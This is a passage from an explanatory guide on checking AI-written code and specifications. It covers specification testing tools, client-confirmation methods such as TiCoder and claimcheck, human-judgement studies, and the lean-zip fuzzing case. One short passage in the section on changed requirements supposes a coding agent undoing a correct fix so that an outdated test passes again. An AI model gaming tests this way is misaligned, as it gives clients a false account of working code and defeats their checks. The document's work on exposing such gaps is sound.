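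Feng and colleagues used random testing because proofs about even simple examples took a lot of work in Lean. In nine minutes, their tests found 13 faults in the reference specifications of VERINA, which has 189 tasks. They also found 18 problems in the 161 tasks of CLEVER, the benchmark that contained LC0033's faulty formula. Their testing is a useful addition to Lahiri's method, but it assumes that each input has only one right output, so on the common-elements task it would report [3,2] as a fault.

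**Altered programs.** The tester can make a small change to a verified program, instead of to its output, and run the verifier again. If the altered program also passes, the specification may be too weak. This method needs a finished program, but it can reveal a weakness on inputs missing from the examples. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied it to the common-elements program. Deleting one `if` block made the program always return an empty list, and Dafny still accepted it.

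The method is slow because somebody has to examine the altered programs that pass. Amaral and colleagues spent eight hours examining 284 of them, from 24 files. Of these, 77 led them to five weak specifications, but 157 behaved exactly like the original program and so were no help in judging the specification. The researchers couldn't draw a conclusion about the other 50. Generating and checking the altered programs took another 22 minutes per file on average.

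A failed proof can mislead the tester too. Misu and colleagues examined an older score that counts every altered program that fails verification as a success for the specification. On 55 specifications, only 27% of these failures happened because the postcondition rejected the altered program. The others were timeouts or unrelated verification errors.

Replacing the whole program with one that returns a default value, such as zero or an empty list, and then running the verifier is so effective that it's worth trying before other alterations. *DafnyCert* reports that, in a sample of 491 Dafny methods, this exposed 68.7% of the weak specifications while using only 0.6% of the altered programs. This test would also have caught LC0033's formula.

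One specification it caught was for a function that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed verification. If the only existing rung is at a height of 463 and the longest allowed step is 1, the right answer is 462.

If no trivial program passes, Dafny can sometimes prove that the specification allows only one output for each input. The tool behind *DafnyCert* calls the function twice with the same input and has Dafny try to prove that the results are equal, using the specification but not the code. It settled 91.3% of 3,910 methods automatically, either with such a proof or with a second program that met the specification but gave a different result. Settling a typical weak specification, one that allows more than one output, took 35 seconds. For most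 of the remaining methods, an AI agent found the evidence for $0.27 each, and Dafny checked it. By this standard, 19 specifications that people had labelled strong were weak.

The standard is too strict for some tasks. For example, the repaired common-elements specification counts as weak because it accepts both [2,3] and [3,2]. The standard also doesn't test whether the one permitted output is the right one. One specification in the dataset allowed exactly one result for each input, but that result wasn't the one the task described.

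**Independent specifications.** The last step is to have two specifications written separately and look for outputs on which they disagree. The two common-elements specifications, for example, disagree on []. *LM2Alloy* (2026) describes a version in which a model writes one specification from a program's documentation and another from its code, in separate sessions. A structural difference between them may mean that the code no longer does what the documentation says, or only that the same condition was written in two ways. Models tend to copy bugs from code into specifications, and this method can help expose those bugs because they should conflict with the documentation.

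When two specifications disagree, the client can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications with VERINA's references on 188 tasks and found 38 pairs that weren't equivalent. The reference was faulty in 16 of these cases, and the generated specification was clearly wrong in only three. The others involved ambiguous descriptions, slightly different preconditions or an unnecessary rule for breaking ties. The comparison took about eight hours and added only three faults to the 13 that random testing had found in the references in nine minutes, so it makes sense to do it last. If the same model wrote both specifications, it may have made the same mistake in both.

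### Where the examples come from

Most of these steps depend on somebody knowing the right output, and an AI often supplies that too. LeetProof's model wrote about ten examples along with each specification, taking some from the task description and making up others. The three incorrect specifications passed the tests because the examples happened to satisfy their mistaken restrictions. In one of them, the model had taken a limit meant for the inputs and applied it to the output as well. More random testing wouldn't have helped, because the examples didn't include a correct output that violated the mistaken restriction.

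Spec-Harness has a related limitation, because its expected outputs come from a reference program. If an AI misread the request when it wrote that program, a specification could score 100% on all four measures and still describe the wrong behaviour.

A specification with a perfect completeness score can be wrong too. The online shop's refund postcondition allows exactly one result for each valid input, so it rejects every altered output, but it still halves the refund for broken items. Or suppose the client who asked for common elements wants to keep repeated values. The lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] have no repeats, so the expected output is [2,3] either way, and the repaired specification passes every test in the table. But for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], this client expects [2,2], and the specification allows only [2]. Testing this example would expose the misreading, but only if someone who knew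 what the client wanted supplied the expected output.

In Lahiri's experiment, for example, GPT-4 chose the wrong reading of "remove duplicates" and kept one copy of each number. The soundness check could catch the error because the examples came from an existing benchmark rather than from GPT-4.

People are also good at finding awkward cases. Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications on inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs, and these inputs exposed faults that the official tests missed. An AI judge missed 26% of the faults that the full set of tests caught. Most clients can't produce hundreds of such cases, but a few may be enough. When Misu and colleagues compared five examples per task with twelve, the share of specifications that reached a given score changed by only about two percentage points on average. But they had chosen the five from at least 100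 candidates to exercise as many parts of the program as possible, so five ordinary purchases from the online shop would be much less useful.

The AI can suggest varied inputs, but the client should write the expected outputs without seeing the AI's answers. The computer can then generate the altered outputs. For the shop, the inputs should include a return on day 30, one on day 31, an opened item with an odd price and something the shop would refuse to refund. If the owner tries to write an example for a broken item, they will find that the function has no input for whether the item was broken. No automatic test of the existing specification would have revealed this omission.

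## Asking the client to confirm the specification

Only the client can say whether a specification matches what they want, but most clients can't read formal logic and few will answer dozens of questions. The AI therefore has to ask questions that each settle a lot about the specification, in a form the client can answer.

### Choosing the question

TiCoder, the research tool that looks for ambiguities by comparing several programs, first appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a later version, which works like this:

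1. A model writes many programs and many tests from the client's request.
2. The computer runs every test on every program.
3. TiCoder picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the client whether it is right.
4. The client answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
5. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer, then asks another question or stops.
6. The client receives the approved tests and the remaining programs, with those that pass the most generated tests first.

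To find the test that splits the programs most evenly, TiCoder counts how many programs pass each test and how many fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. A test that half the programs pass scores 1, and a test that all of them pass or all of them fail scores 0. With an even split, either answer removes half the programs, so three well-chosen questions could separate eight different readings of a request.

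An answer of "undefined" means that the input isn't valid, such as a negative number for a square-root function, and it removes no candidate programs. In one case, the highest-scoring test used an empty list, on which 61 of 80 programs crashed. Crashes don't affect the score, so TiCoder used a question on an input that the function was never meant to handle.

### The shared-elements dialogue

Lahiri illustrates TiCoder with the request behind the common-elements specification, "find the shared elements from two lists". The tool asks about two tests:

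```python
common([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]) == [2, 3]   # client: yes
common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2, 2]   # client: no
```

The second answer tells the AI that this client doesn't want repeated values. To see what each answer achieves, suppose the model had written five programs:

| Programs | First pair of lists | Second pair of lists |
|---|---|---|
| Two that keep one copy of each shared value | [2,3] | [2] |
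| Two that keep every element of the first list that is also in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| One that adds a value for every matching pair | [2,3] | [2,2,2,2] |

The first test scores 0 because all five programs pass it, and the client's "yes" removes none of them. The second test scores 2/3 because two programs pass it and three fail. The client's "no" removes the two that return [2,2].

The last program is plainly wrong, but it remains because it doesn't return [2,2] either. To remove it, the client has to give the right output, [2]. A second version of TiCoder prompts the client for the right output whenever they reject a test.

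A test can only cover what the function's inputs and outputs express. The online shop's owner could settle whether day 30 counts by confirming or rejecting `refund(2000, 30, False) == 2000`. No test of this function could settle when the 30 days start, but the owner's answer to a question about a whole purchase could: "A customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 12 March and returns it unopened on 5 April. How much do they get back?" The owner can answer that without knowing the function exists.

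### Results with people and simulated clients

Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 people. The study lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Each person did three small Python tasks, each with a different assistant. The first assistant showed four faulty programs written by an AI and a correct one from the MBPP benchmark. The second asked yes-or-no questions about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third asked the participant for the expected outputs of the same tests.

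Participants judged the programs correctly 40% of the time with the first assistant, 84% with the second and 64% with the third. Only the rise to 84% was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder, and the questions didn't make them slower overall. Correct answers to the tests left three or four programs to choose from instead of five, so a random guess would be right at most 33% of the time, up from 20%. The tests must also have helped in other ways, perhaps by giving people something concrete to think about. However, each percentage comes from only 15 answers about very small functions.

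The difference between 84% and 64% is a reason not to rely too heavily on a client's approval. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 accepted it, but when the assistant hid the answer, half the participants wrote 3. Some of the people who approved 0 would therefore probably have given a different answer. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that participants might also have missed the mistake if the test's answer had been 3. But participants all rejected the two wrong tests in another task, so they weren't approving everything.

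After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider an option to skip a question essential. Real clients may make fewer such mistakes. Answering "3" was an error for the participants because they were working from somebody else's description, but a client who gives that answer may want 3.

The larger experiments used simulated clients that took their answers from a correct program. On the MBPP tasks, GPT-4-32k's first program was right 67.1% of the time without questions, 81.6% after one yes-or-no question and 83.7% after five. Most of the benefit came from the first question, so busy clients may not need to answer many. But simulated clients never make mistakes, so these gains are an upper limit. Newer models would probably gain less on such simple tasks, because they get more of them right without questions.

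### How well people judge formal specifications

The AI could instead show the client the formal specification and ask for approval. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can judge such a specification. Its 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and rules for the blue team written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rules would win the game. A client has to make the same kind of judgement about whether everything the specification allows is acceptable.

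The participants were right 45% of the time. Guessing randomly among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid. The participants did well on valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they had found one winning plan.

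People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher on average, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also showed some of the rules as English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but neither format made a significant difference to their accuracy.

Requiring people to work through examples did not significantly improve their accuracy in *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), which tested 55 people with a similar game. Some participants had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a specification before calling it valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. Accuracy was 62% for those who only read the specification, 66% for those who drew paths, and 67% for those who also learned whether their paths obeyed the rules. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Drawing the paths roughly doubled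 the time.

This finding may not apply to TiCoder, which also relies on examples, because Hurley and colleagues' participants had to find their own, and this may have drawn their attention to a few of the possible paths. TiCoder's examples come from a computer that has already looked for disagreements. Hurley and colleagues suggest that tools could automatically show people edge cases where a plan meets the requirements but violates the intent. One participant looked for these cases unaided by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. A client could similarly ask what the worst program that satisfies a specification would do.

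The robot games are far from ordinary software, and many of the participants had no technical background. A more recent study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), comes closer. Its 86 participants judged whether postconditions matched what small Python functions do. Some of the postconditions were wrong, and the quality of the English comments beside them varied. The programmers judged poorly and were overconfident, so hiring a programmer to approve the formulas doesn't solve the client's problem.

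People may not have to read the formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for learning a temporal logic specification from a person who only labels example sequences of events and answers questions in plain language.

### Translating the specification back into English

A back-translation turns a formal specification into plain language so that someone can compare it with the original request. If the translator has already seen the request, it may describe what the specification should mean instead of what it does mean. Midspiral's claimcheck, a hackathon project released in February 2026, is meant to prevent this by dividing the work between two models.

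Socket's *claimcheck* page documents the tool's procedure. Somebody, usually a programmer or an AI agent, first claims that a lemma (a statement for Dafny to prove) covers a requirement. One model translates the lemma into English without seeing the requirement. A second model compares the translation with the requirement and marks the pair as confirmed or disputed.

Suppose the shop's requirement is "a customer who returns an unopened item within 30 days gets a full refund", and the AI has proved this only for `days < 30`. The first model should write "fewer than 30 days", and the second may detect that day 30 is missing. But if the second model also interprets "within 30 days" as "fewer than 30", it will confirm that the two match.

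The developers tested claimcheck on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas, including eight lemmas they deliberately made wrong. Some of these eight were always true, and others were too weak or covered too few cases. Over three runs, claimcheck got 104 of 108 verdicts right (96.3%). When a single model did both steps in one prompt, it got 31 of 36 right (86.1%). Claude Code, which saw the lemma and the requirement together, got 25 of 36 right (69.4%).

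A tool that confirmed every pair would score 77.8%, since 28 of the 36 were good, and that is better than Claude Code did. The documentation doesn't report how many of the wrong lemmas each method caught. At worst, the two-model method's four errors were all wrong lemmas that it confirmed, and it caught the other 20 of 24. That would still be useful, but the test is very small, and the developers ran the other two methods only once. They also attribute part of Claude Code's low score to its general-purpose instructions and lack of structured output, so separating the two steps may not account for the whole difference.

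claimcheck examines only the pairs it receives. If a requirement has no lemma, nobody has claimed that one covers it, and the tool has nothing to compare. The client could receive a report in which every pair is confirmed, although half the requirements are missing from it. A simple precaution is to start from the client's own list of requirements and mark those without a lemma. Even that wouldn't help with broken items, which the shop owner never mentioned.

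The translation may also leave out definitions. In the documentation's example, the requirement is that a counter never goes below zero, and the lemma states that if the counter satisfies a condition called `Inv`, its value is at least zero. The input includes the lemma but not the definition of `Inv`. If no counter could satisfy `Inv`, the lemma would be trivially true and guarantee nothing, but its English translation would look the same.

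### A formal language that looks like English

Another possibility is to write the specification in a formal language that the client can read directly. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, designed one for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing servers. One specification in it reads:

```text
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
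```

In Ansible, a request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within the remote machine, or from the machine in control (the "controller") to the remote one. Councilman and colleagues meant the first, but all six models they tried wrote code that copied the file from the controller. A client who reads "from remote" or "from controller" in the specification might notice the difference.

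The language also leaves out details that the client probably doesn't know. For example, the numerical library numpy has a different package name on Debian than on some other systems. A client asked to confirm the package name would probably just agree. The specification therefore contains only "numpy", and the system looks up the package name in a database of facts about packages and files.

The system, Astrogator, then checks whether an AI-written program satisfies the specification. Six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and 334 were correct according to tests and some manual inspection. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). About 20% of the programs it accepted were therefore incorrect, compared with 73% of all the programs.

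Catching many of the remaining faults would require asking the client another question. Of the 70 faulty programs that Astrogator accepted, 61 would have been correct if an extra assumption held, such as that a certain user account already exists. The system can list these assumptions, but nobody reviewed them in the experiment. If a client had rejected all 61 programs and none of the correct ones, about 3% of the accepted programs would have been faulty.

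That is a best case, because the researchers wrote all the specifications by hand and report no test of whether clients understand them. The 83% and 92% measure how well Astrogator compares programs with specifications that were presumably correct. Councilman and colleagues also doubt that the approach would work for a general-purpose language such as Python, where a readable specification language would be either too limited or cluttered with technical details.

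### Reviewing the program in English

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Python but starts from the code. The paper first examines about 400 bugs in programs written by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. More than 80% were visible in an English description of what the program did. Of these, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something unspecified and the model filled the gap with a plausible guess.

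The VLP system translates an AI-written program into structured English. Fixed rules do most of the translation, so "if", "for each" and variable names carry over exactly. A model describes only the parts that would otherwise be hard to read, such as calls to software libraries. One sample line begins "For each document in document_collection" and then describes how the program collects keywords in a list.

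The client doesn't have to read the whole description. A model links each part of the request to the matching lines, then asks the client about any part with no matching line, any line that nothing in the request calls for, and any match that doesn't quite fit. This covers some of what claimcheck misses, because the model asks about any requirement with no counterpart in the program. After the client answers, the system repairs the code and uses automatic tools to look for inputs that violate the confirmed conditions.

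For the refund function, VLP might notice that the owner's message doesn't mention rounding and ask about the odd half-cent. It would be less likely to ask about broken items, which neither the message nor the program mentions. Yuan and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures in general programming tasks involved steps that the request never mentioned.

The system raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. It also did better than TiCoder. However, the client in these experiments was an AI that could see a correct program. Three people compared the AI's answers with those of real users and found them reasonably similar.

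The study with real people was small, with eight participants, half of whom had little programming experience. They used four methods on eight tasks, so each method had 16 attempts. Their success rate with VLP was between the rates that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached with simulated clients. Participants rated VLP highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident about using it, and found it less laborious than TiCoder. VLP took longer than the other methods on short tasks. The confidence rating is the least reassuring of these results, given how confident the experts in Siu and colleagues' study were in their wrong answers.

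The number of questions is a bigger problem. With GPT-5.4, VLP asked an average of 8.8 questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it asked 2.9 and 11.6 but found fewer of the problems. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, so most were worth asking. But few clients would answer the 86th question as carefully as the first.

### Whether prose loses the precision

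People use formal specifications because ordinary language is ambiguous, so it may seem self-defeating to turn them back into prose. Prose may also make people less careful. Hurley and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which readers of natural-language specifications relied on everyday habits of interpretation instead of the logic. They left English translations out of their own study for this reason.

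When a client approves a prose translation of a formal specification, the verifier still checks the formula, so a poor translation doesn't affect the proof. But the client may have approved a different rule from the one the verifier checked. For example, if the prose says "within 30 days" and the formula says `days < 30`, the client would probably count day 30, but the formula excludes it.

Councilman and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues have a better reply, which is to restrict the English so that each sentence has only one formal meaning. This removes the ambiguity for the computer, but people can still misunderstand a precise sentence. The faulty LC0033 specification, which was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates, would read something like this in careful English:

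> A value is in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. The output is in ascending order.

This translation is accurate, and many clients would probably approve it without noticing that it allows an empty output. The difficulty is in the logic rather than the symbols, which may be why the English version didn't help the participants in Siu and colleagues' study.

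A concrete question would work better, such as "For the list [5,3,5,2], this rule would accept an empty list. Is that all right?" Almost any client could answer it. The automatic searches used to test specifications can find such outputs, and asking about them leaves the formula as precise as before. The client never has to approve the whole formula, but their answers cover only the examples they saw. It is probably best to show the client both a short English summary, in which they may notice an omission, and a few examples chosen to expose mistakes.

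### Approval without reading

All of these methods assume that the client pays attention, but the interviews about Kiro and similar tools showed that clients often don't. Clicking "approve" is usually the quickest way to get to the working program. Siu and colleagues also found that even people who are trying tend to accept specifications they should reject.

Some ways of asking make it harder for the client to approve a specification without thinking. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, rather than whether a particular one is. For the shop, "Does a return on day 30 get a full refund or nothing?" is better than "Day 30 counts. Approve?", because the owner has to pick an answer. An open question, such as "How much does the customer get back on day 30?", doesn't suggest an answer, but people in the TiCoder study made more mistakes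 when they had to supply the output themselves. If the client's answer differs from the AI's, the AI can show both and ask again before it discards anything.

A delegation tool has to keep the number of questions small. In a pilot for the 2026 study of programmers, participants began to lose attention after ten items. The main study also included three attention checks. A delegation tool could do the same by occasionally including an obviously wrong test. If the client approves it, their other approvals are unreliable too.

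Even a careful client can only confirm what they know. The shop owner can decide whether day 30 counts, but may not know whether consumer law requires a full refund for broken items, and their accountant might be better to ask about half-cents. An AI that asks the owner anyway will get an answer that looks as authoritative as the others. The options should therefore include "I don't know", and if the owner chooses it, the AI should leave the clause marked as an assumption until someone who knows has answered.

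## Finding what a passed check leaves out

After the client confirms the specification and the AI finishes the program, the client usually gets a short report, such as "all tests pass" or "verified". Even a true report can be a poor reason to accept the work, because it omits which code was checked, for which property and under which assumptions. The compression library lean-zip is a good case to practise on because its proofs are public, its promoters made strong claims about it, and an outsider then spent a weekend trying to break it.

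### What Lean proved about lean-zip

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and countless programs contain it. Early in 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean. De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing test suite, and then proved several theorems about it. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it behaves the same way, was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

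In simplified notation, the main theorem is:

```text
for all data smaller than 1 GiB, and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

No test suite could cover so many inputs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk given in March, summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." That is already too strong, since the theorem excludes anything of 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) or more. But the property itself is a bigger limitation. These two functions satisfy it as well:

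```python
def compress(data, level):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data
```

Both functions leave the data unchanged, so the original always comes back. A more realistic program could also be wrong. The zlib format ends with a checksum, a number used to detect damaged data. If the compressor wrote the checksum's bytes in reverse order and the decompressor read them in that order, the theorem would still hold, but other zlib programs would reject nearly every file the compressor produced.

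### Evidence that it follows the zlib format

The theorem therefore doesn't show that lean-zip reads and writes real zlib files. The existing tests are better evidence, because the two functions above would fail any test that had them decompress a file made by the C library. De Moura writes that passing the suite confirmed that the two libraries behave equivalently, but it confirmed this only for the inputs in the suite.

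The project also has further theorems. *Why Lean?* (2026), an outside review partly based on Claude Code's reading of the repository, lists several of them:

- In lean-zip's Huffman codes, which give common symbols shorter codes, no code is the beginning of another. The decoder can therefore always tell where a symbol ends.
- The code that reads single bits from the file never loses its place.
- The checksum of two joined pieces of data follows from the checksum of the first piece and the contents of the second.

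These make it much more likely that the program works as intended, but they don't determine the format. Many other formats use Huffman codes, and a checksum that was always zero would have the third property. None of the theorems in the review comes closer to stating the zlib standard, but the repository contains 42 files of specifications and proofs, so other theorems there may.

*An implementation of Deflate in Coq* (Senjak and Hofmann, 2016) contains such a statement. It formally specifies Deflate, the format of the data in zlib files, because Senjak and Hofmann found the published standard unclear in places. (Coq is the former name of the proof assistant Rocq.) With a specification like theirs, one could prove that whenever the decompressor turns a file into some data, the standard assigns the same data to that file. By the round-trip theorem, decompressing `compress(data, level)` returns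 the original data, so the standard would also assign the original data to that compressed file, and any correct Deflate program could read it.

The client would also need the converse, that the decompressor accepts every valid file. Otherwise it might handle only files from its own compressor. Somebody also has to check the formal version of the standard against the prose document, because no proof can show that the two match. Senjak (2018), a doctoral thesis on the same work, rightly calls its main contribution a "well-tested formalization".

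A compressor could meet all of these requirements without compressing anything. Deflate allows a program to store data unchanged, with a few extra bytes around it, so a compressor that always did this would pass the round-trip test and conform to the standard. The best check is probably to measure file sizes on typical data, because no lossless compressor can shrink every input.

A client can get evidence about the format with little effort by using the C library as a reference program and exchanging files with it in both directions. But they should first find out which code they are running. *lean-zip*, the project's March 2026 README by kim-em (Morrison's GitHub account), describes the project as Lean "bindings" for zlib, meaning a way to call the C code from Lean. The examples call `Zlib.compress`, while the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`. A client who copied the examples would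 probably be running the C library, and nothing about that library has been proved in Lean.

### A hundred million runs

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a much rougher test. Its author had Claude fuzz lean-zip, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. The author first removed the theorems, documentation and C bindings so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early.

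Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. The fuzzers covered compression, decompression and the code that unpacks ZIP and tar archives. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but did find two faults.

The first was a crash in the code that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of each item inside it. A 156-byte file with a recorded item size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made lean-zip try to allocate that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the real size of the file. Lean-zip's archive reader had no theorems, so it was an omitted component, a part of the delivered software that the proofs don't cover.

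The second fault was in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using the extra space in front of the data for its own information. It calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero at 2^64. If a ZIP file claimed the largest possible size, n = 2^64 − 1, the result was 23 instead of 2^64 + 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but didn't limit how much of the file the program could read into them. Such an overflow can let an attacker overwrite other parts of memory.

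The runtime belongs to the trusted computing base, the software and hardware that a proof assumes to be correct. Proving more theorems about lean-zip's own code would not have removed this fault, and every Lean program that used the same function had it. Lean version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, fixed it and changed similar calculations so that any future overflow causes a crash (Lean, 2026). Everyone who had compiled a program with an older version needed to update Lean and rebuild the program.

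The two faults call for different responses, but the same unchecked number triggered both. If the archive reader had checked the claimed size against the file, the attack on the runtime would have failed too. The client should review unverified code especially carefully when it handles files from untrusted sources and passes values to the rest of the program.

It is easy to misjudge which code the proofs cover. The blog post itself first describes the stripped-down copy, including its archive handling, as "purely the verified code", and only later explains that the archive module had no theorems. The effort that proofs take is a likely reason for such omissions. According to *Why Lean?*, Claude needed four sessions to write the decompressor and 25 to prove it correct, and the compressor and the full round-trip proofs took about 80 more. Leaving the archive reader unproved may have been sensible,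 provided that its users know.

The proofs may have contributed little to the absence of memory errors. The round-trip theorem isn't about memory, and Claude found no memory errors in the unproved archive code either. Claude, which hadn't seen the theorems, attributed the absence to Lean's type system. The client also can't tell from a hundred million runs without a memory error whether the compressed files are valid zlib.

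### Whether the title was fair

The post's title annoyed some readers. In the Hacker News discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), the commenter ctmnt objected that the author had found no errors in the proved code. This is correct. Both faults were outside the proofs, as the post states, and no theorem turned out to be false. Someone who read only the title might think that Lean had accepted a bad proof.

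However, the title repeats a claim that lean-zip's promoters had made. In a talk in March, De Moura announced that the AI had "proved that the code is correct", without mentioning that this didn't apply to the archive reader. Clients install the whole library, so a crash caused by a customer's upload harms them even if the fault is in a file the proof doesn't cover. The announcement therefore overstated the proof at least as much as the title overstated the finding.

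In May, after the fuzzing, another talk by de Moura (2026), also called *Lean*, added the words "Round-trip correctness, every compression level". This is a much better report, because a client can ask what round-trip correctness doesn't cover. But the talk still included the phrase "proved the code correct", as did a talk from Lean in June.

The result fits earlier experience with CompCert, a verified C compiler. According to the post, random testing found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations. Regehr (2026), who had fuzzed CompCert about 15 years earlier, noticed the similarity.

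*Why Lean?* concludes, more gloomily, that verification moves vulnerabilities to the boundary of the verified part, in something close to a conservation law. Attackers will certainly target the boundary. Another of the review's examples, a library for cryptographic circuits, shows this boundary clearly. Its proofs cover the circuits but not the code that exports them to the program that runs them. But the comparison to a conservation law seems wrong, because a proof that removes a fault from the decompressor doesn't create one in the archive reader. The proof also leaves less code for people to inspect.

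### When the requirement changes

A check can also become outdated without any change to the code. Eisele (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, describes an online shopping cart built with IBM's coding agent Bob. Eisele changed a period in the design from 30 to 90 days, but the code and the tests still used 30 days. The tests therefore still passed, and every requirement was still linked to its tests by an identification number.

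Suppose the owner of the online shop makes the same change to the refund period. Two of the existing tests are:

```python
assert refund(2000, 30, False) == 2000
assert refund(2000, 31, False) == 0
```

Both tests pass on the old program, which now wrongly refuses a refund on day 60. Once someone corrects the program, the second test fails, and an agent might undo the correction, just as it might undo full refunds for broken items.

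The remedy is to write a test of the new decision first, such as `assert refund(2000, 60, False) == 2000`, and run it before changing the program, when it should fail. If every test passes right after the owner announces a new rule, the tests don't cover that rule. Links between requirements and tests would be more useful if they also recorded which wording of the requirement each test was written for, since a requirement's ID number stays the same when its wording changes.

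### Comparing the gaps with another list

The gaps described so far are a specification that allows too much or describes the wrong thing, an omitted component, a fault in the trusted computing base, and a changed requirement. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an issue of formal methods writer Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, gives a different list: invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions.

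Wayne's example of a wrong property is leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Several people have proved versions of it correct, but the proofs count characters as the computer stores them. A Hebrew letter with vowel marks can count as several characters while taking up the space of one, so the padded text can come out too narrow. People want the text to look aligned on the screen, but Wayne points out that this property may be too hard to express because it depends on things like the font. The client should ask for the report to list such wishes as unchecked.

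Wrong assumptions include more than faults in the trusted computing base. A program may assume that a list is sorted, that there is enough memory, or that another company's service answers in a certain format. That company can change the format long after the proof is finished. In Jackson's terms, the environment E has then changed, while the specification S and the requirement R have not. The list of gaps therefore needs a broader entry than "changed requirement", and the client needs to repeat some checks after delivery.

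The list does not include invalid proofs. Proof languages let people mark a statement as true for now and prove it later, and a proof that still contains such a marker is worthless. *Why Lean?* reports that lean-zip has no such markers left. Proof checkers also have bugs, including one in Lean's kernel that Lean (2026) fixed in July, but Wayne considers such bugs much rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong.

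The gap in Eisele's Java inventory example can also be called an omission, though here the checks left out the entire program that customers would use. A model checker, a tool that explores the possible sequences of steps in a simplified description of a system, found a sequence in which two callers could both reserve the last item. A separate Lean proof confirmed the arithmetic. Neither check showed that the Java code matched the formal description.

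Wayne admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. A famous bug in binary search occurred because a sum became too large for the computer's integers. The fault could lie in the property, which was about integers of any size, or in the assumption that no sum would overflow. The distinction hardly matters to the client, as long as the report includes the limit on integer size.

### An acceptance record

A client can ask the AI for a record with one line for each thing the software has to do or relies on. Each line states whether anyone proved or tested it, or merely assumed it, and who wrote and approved it. For lean-zip in late April 2026, it might look like this:

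| Clause | Evidence | Written by | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompressing compressed data returns the original | Proved, at every compression level | Morrison chose it; Claude probably wrote the formula | Morrison, by choosing it |
| The data is below a size limit | Assumed in the proof | Claude | Nobody named |
| Files follow the zlib format | Tested with the existing suite; some supporting theorems | zlib's developers wrote the tests | Nobody named |
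| Compressed files are smaller | None reported | Nobody | Nobody |
| Malformed archives don't crash the program | 47 test files; fuzzing found a crash | The project wrote the test files | Nobody named |
| Streaming decompression can't produce unlimited output | None; the README lists this as a known limitation | Nobody | Nobody |
| Nobody replaces a folder while an archive is unpacking | Assumed; the README warns of an attack | kim-em | kim-em |
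| The runtime, compiler, operating system and hardware work | Assumed; Lean fixed one runtime fault | Nobody | Nobody |
| The client's program calls the proved functions | Assumed; the README's examples call others | Nobody | Nobody |

The record should also name the versions of the code and of Lean, since the runtime fault depends on them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* recommends running Lean's `#print axioms` command, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list shows whether a proof is unfinished or relies on the compiler as well as the proof checker. An agent can attach this output to the record in seconds.

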